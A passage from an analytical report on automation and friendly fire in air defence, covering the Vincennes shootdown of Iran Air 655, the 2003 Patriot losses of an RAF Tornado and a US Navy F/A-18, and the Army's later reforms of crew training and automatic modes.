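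Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers had planned to fire while the reports were still correct, which supports Crowe. But he then waited because the ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, so a report of a steady climb might well have made him wait again.

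### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes. It exchanged track data with Vincennes by computer and also followed the airliner on its own radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, accepted Vincennes's report that the aircraft was an F-14. He then found that it was climbing, flying fairly slowly and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Carlson judged it "not a threat" and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

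Some of Carlson's crew went further and recognised an airliner's IFF code. Two of them recalled evaluating it as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular service. One remembered reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson did not learn of their conclusion until minutes after the airliner had fallen into the sea. Cox writes that Carlson had recognised a civil airliner, but Fogarty's report and Carlson's account support the narrower claim that he judged it to be no threat.

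Carlson was astonished to hear that Vincennes meant to shoot. He went through the evidence again and began to doubt himself. Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, so he thought that Rogers "must know something I don't know". Psychologists usually study automation bias in people who operate the machine, but here the reputation of a machine on another ship helped keep Carlson from raising a correct objection, even though its data supported his view. He later accepted part of the blame for not speaking up.

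The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was flying almost straight at Vincennes but would pass Sides at a distance. Wrongly judging it harmless would therefore have been more dangerous for Rogers than for Carlson. Still, Carlson had no better information than the cruiser's crew, and he reached a safer judgment by looking at the aircraft's behaviour instead of its label.

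### Accurate sensors, poor displays

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and Crowe wrote that its sensor data were accurate. The tapes, information from Sides and intelligence all showed that the aircraft had climbed continuously and used its proper civil code. Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis team, was still giving talks about the case two decades later. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2009) announced that he would counter several myths about it.

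This finding clears the radar, but the large screens that the senior officers shared did not show whether the aircraft was climbing, which the crew needed to know. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to those screens and finding a way to make the IFF gate follow a selected track automatically. Crowe also wanted the screens to show the word "ascending" or "descending". After seeing a mock-up of the system, he recommended a broader redesign so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between displays.

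The senior air-defence officer's screen also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was three or four miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers considered this suspicious because the airliners he had seen before kept close to the centre line.

Fogarty also thought the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean. He wrote that the Navy's weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Near an airfield, a faster missile system did not give the captain more time to identify an aircraft before firing.

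### Who was to blame

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no one in the Navy had been culpably negligent. Crowe agreed, and placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner take off into it. Crist had given one officer an administrative censure, but the defence secretary, on Crowe's advice, ordered him to withdraw it, according to the copy of the report released by the U.S. Department of Defense. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

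Much of Crowe's case depended on where the ships were and who attacked first. He had told reporters that Vincennes was in international waters, but it had entered Iranian waters. Fogarty recorded this in his full report, though the public version of 1988 omitted it. Crowe later admitted the error. Rogers continued to deny that his ship had entered Iranian waters.

The rules of engagement let a ship follow an attacker into Iranian waters only if the attacker still posed an imminent threat, so the order of events matters more than the crossing itself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two American ships entered Iranian waters at about 9:40 and Rogers received permission to fire at 9:41. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards Vincennes at 9:42. If so, the boats were not yet closing in when Rogers asked for permission, although he told headquarters that they were.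 The helicopter pilot admitted under oath that he had gone within two or three miles of the boats, when he was supposed to stay four miles away.

Carlson became the best-known critic. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* (1989) reported his view that the cruiser had been "consistently aggressive" for a month, and that other officers had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". He later complained that Fogarty had not pursued whether Sides and Vincennes together had enough information to prevent the shooting. Fogarty had closely examined how the crew misread its data, but he gave much less attention to why the ship was in a gun battle at all. He was also a senior planner at Central Command, whose forces he was investigating, so critics had a fair reason to want a more independent inquiry.

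Their strongest point concerns the short time Rogers had to decide, which Crowe treated as imposed by events. But Vincennes had spent about half an hour heading towards the boats at high speed, when it could have slowed down or stayed away. The airliner would have taken off either way, and a crew that was not fighting boats could have given it far more attention in the same few minutes.

### Would automatic mode have held fire?

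Some accounts credit Norman Friedman with the claim that Aegis, left in automatic mode, would not have fired at Flight 655. The supposed source is his 2009 book, which the Strategic Studies Quarterly review *Network-Centric Warfare* describes as a history of naval command and control. Neither the attribution nor the claim has been confirmed. The closest official statement is Fogarty's opinion that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he "might not have engaged". This opinion concerns what a captain might have done with better data and does not address what the computer would have done with authority to fire.

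The doctrine rules give the claim some support. The automatic identification rule applied to very fast aircraft above 55,000 feet. Flight 655 never rose above about 13,500 feet and flew at a third of the rule's minimum speed, so the computer would not have labelled it an enemy under that rule. A firing rule that required a dive would not have applied either, because the computer's data showed the aircraft climbing.

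But a person had already labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" by hand. If a rule had allowed automatic fire at any aircraft with that label inside 20 miles, the missiles could have launched at 9:52, about two minutes earlier than they did, and Rogers's hesitation would not have delayed them. None of the legible rules on the list allows automatic missile fire, but censors removed the entire first entry.

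Fogarty noted that Iranian F-14s usually patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and that an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370, so the computer could not have told them apart by speed alone. A stricter rule that spared every aircraft flying like Flight 655 would also have spared an F-14 that copied an airliner's climb and IFF code until it was close enough to attack.

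## Patriot and the British Tornado, March 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer in Kuwait labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile. The crew read the screen correctly and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. Aboard Vincennes, the computer had tracked the aircraft correctly, but people had misread what it showed.

### How Patriot sorted its tracks

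A Patriot battery's radar feeds a computer in a truck-mounted control station, where the crew sits. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a U.S. Army field manual, every target is identified as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the computer can send a launch command once a target is identified as hostile. The system also classifies each track by type, and three types mattered in 2003.

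| Classification | What it covers | What a Patriot crew could do about it in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-breathing threat | Aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, whose engines take in air | No assigned role |
| Tactical ballistic missile | Short-range missiles such as the Scud | Engage it, as the battery's main task |
| Anti-radiation missile | Missiles that home in on a radar's own transmissions | Engage it in self-defence |

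The right-hand column comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. In this war, the label on a track determined both how the object was classified and whether the crew could shoot at it. Others were responsible for dealing with a track labelled as an aircraft, but the crew could fire at the same track if it was labelled as an anti-radiation missile, because that meant their own radar was under attack.

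Two settings determined how much the computer did alone. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement and, separately, automatic and manual modes for identification. The engagement mode determined only whether an operator had to approve a shot, so a battery could require that approval while letting the computer alone decide what was hostile.

When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic engagement, according to Hawley. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, because the automatic mode appeared to work against Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, but it hit none of them, and the Army finished the war confident in the system.

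### The loss of ZG710

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which the US Army assisted.

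The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and launched. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, so they had a recent reason to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence did not state which engagement mode the battery was in, but it described the crew as making the decision.

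The Tornado's pilot followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. Whoever wrote those procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT (McCarthy, 2013), describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until near the runway and then dives. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile because it was moving fast and descending towards the radar.

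The Tornado fitted Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because those criteria were, in the board's words, "very broad". They were designed to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

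The crew's own IFF check added little, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the Tornado. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted query, called Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

Ground crew tested the Mode 4 IFF on the Tornado, ZG710, before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF query during the flight. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but to use it they would have needed to know that theirs had failed.

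Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. McCarthy regards Mode 1 as a second check that could have caught the error, and the board counted its absence as a contributory factor. It is doubtful how much it would have helped, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

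The codes were probably missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters, which would normally have supplied IFF codes and a wider picture of the air traffic. The Army calls a battery working apart from headquarters "autonomous", whatever its computer is doing. The crew could talk to the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy judges this relay too slow for anyone to have checked the track in the time available.

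Voice communication was fast enough for preparations, though. McCarthy points out that headquarters could have told the crew by voice to narrow the missile criteria, which operators could do by hand at their console. The crew could also have typed in the Mode 1 codes there. Both steps had to be taken before the night of the 23rd, and someone at headquarters had to recognise that a battery with only one working means of identification was a danger to aircraft.

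The Patriot crew had followed its rules. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command reported no negligence and no disciplinary action, and blamed the misidentification on a failure in the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British account is more convincing, because transponders fail often enough that a defence which kills a friendly aircrew when one fails is itself faulty.

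### What a short delay would have changed

The board's most useful finding was that ZG710 "would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed" if the crew had held fire a little longer. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which keeps heading for the radar. Once the aircraft left that path on its way to the runway, the computer would have withdrawn the classification that justified firing.

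Patriot training taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Flight International (2004) called this crew "newly trained", while the board considered them fully trained. Both may be true, because the board criticised the content of the training, which covered generic threats but included little on those specific to Iraq or on recognising a false alarm. An operator who has never practised recognising a false alarm has no particular reason to take part of a minute to check whether a missile is real.

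Waiting was risky. If the object had been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for the crew's own position, and each second of delay would have left less time to intercept it. The board did not say how long a delay it had in mind or at what point in their minute the crew fired. But crews that follow a rule to fire early give up the time remaining before the last safe moment, and in this case the crew would probably have learned in that time what the object was.

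This also complicates the usual case for keeping a person in the loop. A person decided, or at least had the chance to, but had almost no information beyond what the computer had used. A software rule that made the system observe an anti-radiation track for some seconds longer before showing it as a target might have saved the Tornado just as well as a more sceptical operator.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

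On 24 March (25 March according to FlightGlobal), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one, and said the pilot had done the right thing in any case. A day earlier, another Patriot crew had fired at the Tornado after it was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

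StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch. StrategyPage is a weak source for such a specific claim, and the other accounts do not mention it.

Pilots were already worried about Patriot. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, as quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, wrote that Patriot radars had locked on to "more than a few" allied aircraft. The aircrews dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and frantically asked controllers to make the battery break its lock. A count of the aircraft Patriot shot down does not include these incidents.

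### The Defense Science Board's praise and criticism

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance for about ten months and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It conceded that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, but thought that their short range still made them a reasonable test.

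Patriot's record of nine out of nine counts only the missiles it engaged. The Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches, as the analyst Victoria Samson pointed out in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), where she called the claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". Patriot did not need to engage some of the other missiles, including one that exploded shortly after launch. But the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why the system had failed to target several missiles fired at American forces and Kuwait. The success was real, but there is less evidence about missed engagements than the nine-out-of-nine figure suggests.

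The Board found three shortfalls related to the friendly losses, which by then included a Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had shot down in April. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board wanted this done, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The second was that the big American defence systems, Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes, did not reliably share data. People tended to assume that they did, and that all of them showed the same tracks. In practice a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as was the one that shot down ZG710.

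Third, the Board criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic, and the operators had learned to trust the software. The Board said this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But over 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, a ratio the Board rounded to 4,000 to 1. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

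More control alone would have done little for the crew in Kuwait, who could already have refused to fire but had no good reason to. The first two shortfalls the Board identified matter more here than the third, because an operator with a working IFF query or a link to headquarters could have had information that the missile criteria left out. McCarthy goes further and asks whether the Army should let an isolated battery operate at all where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. Keeping this one out of operation would have protected the Tornado, but the battery was guarding troops against missiles that Iraq was firing.

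In a similar incident in March 2026, Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15Es in the early days of the Iran war, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). All six crew members survived. Early reports differed on whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), so the losses cannot yet be attributed to Patriot.

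### How a rare error became 18 per cent of the shots

Suppose that Patriot fired wrongly once in every 20,000 friendly sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. That is an error on 0.005 per cent of flights, which sounds excellent. Over the whole war it gives

41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2 wrong shots

2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent of all engagements

This matches what happened. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The match is expected, because the rate of one in 20,000 comes from the same two losses. But the arithmetic does explain how a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still hit a friend in nearly one engagement in five. There were so few missiles that even a tiny share of the friendly traffic made up a large share of the targets.

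The table varies the number of missiles and the error rate, with 41,000 friendly sorties throughout.

| Missiles engaged | Wrong shots per friendly sortie | Expected wrong shots | Share of shots that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 2% |

In the first three rows, the software performs equally well and shoots down the same two aircraft. The percentage changes only because the enemy fires more missiles. A commander facing 900 missiles might accept the loss of two aircraft in exchange for a fast defence, but that loss is much harder to justify when there are only nine. This is why the Board could call the automatic protocol necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war that took place.

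The rate per sortie differs from the error rate of a single classification, because each flight could pass several batteries and every radar that tracked it had many chances to misidentify it. With about 60 fire units in the field, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each unit had observed each sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one wrong shot for every 1.2 million of them. The real number of observations is unknown, because most batteries were never near most aircraft, but the error rate per observation must have been very small.

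Errors this rare are hard to find by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly sorties without a wrong shot, 50 per cent more than coalition aircraft flew in the war. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical methods, they are compatible with any rate from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. The weak parts were easier to detect than the final error, and the exercises had detected one of them, in Mode 4.

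The 18 per cent figure also combines two classifications with different records. American crews fired at ten tracks that Patriot had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. They also fired at one track that it had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado ZG710. Stricter criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile would not have prevented any successful engagement in this war, although nobody could have known that when the war began.

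## Patriot and the US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

American Patriot crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles in the 2003 war. One was false, and firing on it killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Just after midnight on 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a battery near Karbala in central Iraq shot down his F/A-18 as he returned to his aircraft carrier. Commanders had by then added a safeguard to stop batteries from firing too readily, but it failed the first time an officer began preparing to fire.

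In his last e-mail home, White wrote that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

### An order to get ready

Hawley, the Army psychologist who had warned against Patriot's automatic mode, gives the clearest account of the safeguard. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby, which kept them from firing, but left the computers in automatic mode. Hawley does not explain why they didn't switch to semi-automatic. They probably stayed in automatic because engaging ballistic missiles takes more help from the computer than semi-automatic mode gives.

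A battery's behaviour therefore depended on two settings, and only one combination let it fire without a further decision.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens to a hostile track if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch |

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer who ran the air battle from the battalion's command post, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted them prepared in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at the track as soon as it was ready. In Hawley's view, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

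The battery fired PAC-3 interceptors, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it. Each PAC-3 carries a small radar, called a seeker, that guides it at the end of its flight. When the seeker switched on, there was no ballistic missile to find, but White's aircraft was close enough to detect. According to Trench Art, White had noticed the incoming missile and tried to dodge it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that two PAC-3s hit the aircraft.

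While the launchers were on standby, a person was in the loop, because nothing could fire until somebody acted. The tactical director ordered them to ready to gain time for a decision, but this put everyone on the loop, with only seconds to stop the launch or abort the missiles in flight. He could have kept the decision by having the batteries switch to semi-automatic first, but only if he remembered the problem. Separate commands for preparing to fire and permitting fire would have been safer, but they would also have added a step to every engagement of a real missile.

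The interceptor's seeker offered no further protection. It was designed to find something to hit, and nothing in Hawley's account suggests that it could check whether that object was a missile. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, argued in MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area around the expected target. He thought the missiles that hit the friendly jets had made large course corrections to reach aircraft on quite different paths, which pointed to a fault in their homing. The Army said it was already changing Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, but did not answer that point. If Postol was right, a narrower search might have prevented the PAC-3s from finding a target.

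### What Central Command found

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months after the shooting. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which also labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. The matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post then ordered two missiles to be launched. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify how.

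This account conflicts with Hawley's on what the command post ordered. If it ordered a launch, people decided to fire because of bad information, much as the Tornado's attackers had, but if it only ordered the launchers to be ready, nobody decided to fire. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, lived with the battalion before and during the invasion, but he left before the shooting and relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that an officer at the command post had ordered the launchers made ready, which "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. Central Command may have described this as an order to launch because a launch followed. The agreement on such a specific detail makes Hawley's version more likely, but both accounts could come from the same people in the Army.

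The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command wrote that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, and Hawley used similar words in 2007. Ten years later he described a false track with no object behind it, and an aircraft that was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives an explanation that would reconcile them. Ding writes that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, there was no missile, but the false track came partly from the radars following the F/A-18. The battalion has no recordings to settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of its recorders was working. American batteries had also lacked recorders in 1991, when the Army learned of Patriot's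 clock error from Israeli data.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they had learned in training and from their commanders. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

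### The ghost missiles

Riggs had already seen false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Once, soldiers in the operations centre were following what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

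An officer sent daily reports of the false tracks up the chain of command. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not make the system reproduce them, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the war. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quoted, nobody passed the battery's experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father said nobody had warned the pilots either.

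Agreement between two batteries was poor evidence because the suspected cause, interference between their radars, could produce the same error in both. Each crew would then take the other's report as confirmation. Postol told MIT Technology Review that batteries close together might pick up echoes of each other's radar beams and turn them into false targets. The defence analyst John Pike added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so near one another.

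A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 50 false missile tracks for every real one, and a second battery would detect a real missile 95 per cent of the time. (Riggs wrote of hundreds of false tracks during a war in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, so the ratio is plausible. The other figures are invented.)

| Source of the false tracks | Chance that a second battery shows the same false track | Chance that a track is real once both batteries show it |
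|---|---|---|
| Each radar makes its own errors | 1% | 66% |
| The radars disturb each other | 80% | 2.3% |

Before the second radar's report, the chance of a real missile was about 2 per cent. The second radar's agreement raised it to 66 per cent if the radars' errors were independent, but hardly changed it if both radars made the same errors. The crews probably reasoned as if the errors were independent. A report from a different kind of sensor, or from a radar plane, would have been stronger evidence than one from another Patriot battery.

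The crews had reasons to believe this track was real. Riggs's sources said the symbol looked unlike any of the earlier false ones. The computer had also calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery that fired, which Riggs calls Echo. Intelligence officers had predicted chemical missile attacks in that area.

An operator could have called up more data on the track, including its speed, which would have shown whether the object was flying like a missile or an aircraft. Echo fired before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, a battery called Alpha was following the other F/A-18 when its symbol also changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but because they were farther back, they had more time and examined the flight data first. They held fire, and the second pilot survived.

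The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation but chose not to, because they no longer trusted the system. This was good judgment, but losing trust in a system after a false engagement can also lead a crew to miss a real threat. If one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, the crew would probably have ignored it too.

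### From Safeguard to Iraq

Hawley learned from an engineer at Patriot's main contractor that the system's automatic mode came from Safeguard. The automatic mode used logic designed for nuclear war, while the semi-automatic mode was only a modest step beyond Hawk, the crew-operated missile system that preceded Patriot. The Army included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

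In the late 1970s, some people in the Army wanted automatic operation to be the normal way to use Patriot. Hawley worked on the early studies, which supported the view that it should not be the norm against aircraft, and the Army at first agreed. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, by which time engineers had upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles.

The Army had weak grounds for the confidence it drew from that war. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriot had stopped no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley does not endorse either figure. Whatever the true number, the lack of fratricides was weak evidence that the automatic mode was safe for friendly aircraft, because a few weeks could easily have passed without such a rare error.

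After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre wrote that officers had trained for 12 years mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and that their skill at tracking all other air traffic had "atrophied". A crew needs to track that traffic to recognise that a supposed missile might be a friendly aircraft.

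A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected these faults in later software, and that information about them had not reached training courses or procedures. While developers looked for technical solutions, they assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test had established that operators could. Testers also rated soldiers' performance as part of the weapon's support rather than its effectiveness. An operator's mistake in a test was easy to call an isolated training problem, and most of those problems were never addressed.

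Engineers gradually added automation to Patriot over 25 years, and crews gradually moved from operating the system to supervising it. The Army kept training them to operate it. Hawley quotes the prevailing belief by 2003 as "trusting the system without question".

### The warning of 1992 and the Patriot Vigilance project

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automation in air defence command, which led him to read the research on how people supervise machines. He concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. People who supervise a machine struggle to stay alert and lose the skills they need to take over. More automation can also require more training, because an operator has to understand what the software is doing to correct it. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, and wrote a paper to support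 his case, but "got nowhere".

After the 2003 losses, Hawley gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley is the only source for this story, and the 1992 version was unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the prediction was. He is more modest about his field in general, saying that its researchers can predict well what kinds of error will occur but can say very little about when or how often. An organisation can easily put off such a warning, especially after a war it believes went well.

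The Patriot Vigilance project began in 2004 with an e-mail from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. He asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Official boards had already examined what each operator did, but Vane wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where such losses were almost inevitable.

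Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Hawley traced the problem to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then taught crews to perform routines quickly and assessed them on those routines. It also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions at the batteries and the command post. By the time the war began, the operators were likely to accept whatever the computer displayed, a tendency known as automation bias.

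Vane initially worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators, but Hawley's team warned him against blaming them too much. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operator's role so that soldiers made the real decisions, and develop much more expert crews.

The team was assessing an organisation after two disasters, so it was likely to find warning signs. It had no comparable study of the many crews that avoided an accident. But the misclassifications in tests, the shortened training and the false tracks in Kuwait all came before White's death, and people had reported at least some of them at the time.

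### What the Army and the Air Force changed

The first remedies restricted how Patriot was used rather than improving the system. Commanders barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic, according to Trench Art. The Army's lessons-learned centre recommended manual operation, told units to avoid leaving batteries to work alone, and called for more reliance on agreed routes and safe areas because electronic identification had "low reliability". In earlier exercises, aircraft transponders had jammed when too many radars queried them at once, so crowding batteries together could weaken IFF as well as create false missile tracks. Government Executive reported that the crew of the battery attacked by an F-16 in March had left it on automatic while they took cover. This gives some support to StrategyPage's similar account, although both may have had the same source.

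The Air Force went furthest by taking away the batteries' engagement authority. Patriot launched nothing more in that war, so the absence of further fratricides doesn't show whether Air Force controllers were better at identifying targets. Batteries now had to request permission from another service's headquarters, which could easily take longer than the 25 seconds available to judge a fast missile in the worked example at the start. A battery with a poor radio link, like the one that shot down the Tornado, might have been unable to ask at all. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

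The Army also tried to overhaul how Patriot units made decisions. It developed a large software update and a new fire coordination centre, which would work like the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser and take over decisions from what one description called "two people inside a van". The centre was meant to give decision-makers a wider view of the air traffic, but they would have to use it quickly. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado engagement at less than ten seconds, while the British board reported one minute. He does not explain the difference, and the two figures may be measured from different moments.

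Soldiers trained for a test of this new arrangement from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. They completed the scheduled exercises without reaching the required standard, and simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software to units nevertheless mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance. The test was ambiguous evidence about the new design, because a poorly trained crew can get poor results from a good system, but the Army was about to give the system to crews with the same kind of training.

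By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley thought was perhaps its most important change. It had also increased oversight of engagement decisions. Instructors used scenarios based on the 2003 losses and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification. But courses were not substantially longer, and most of the new material had been added to an old curriculum. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When software tests departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in Iraq.

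The Army still gives the tactical director's job to young officers. In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid Air*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asks his audience to imagine doing it as a first lieutenant of 25 or 26. He was praising the crews who defended the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar against Iran in June 2025. Their success is a reason not to judge a crew by age alone. But Caine stressed that they had deployed to the region repeatedly, and they knew an attack might be coming, which makes vigilance much easier than on an ordinary night.

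### When automatic fire is the better choice

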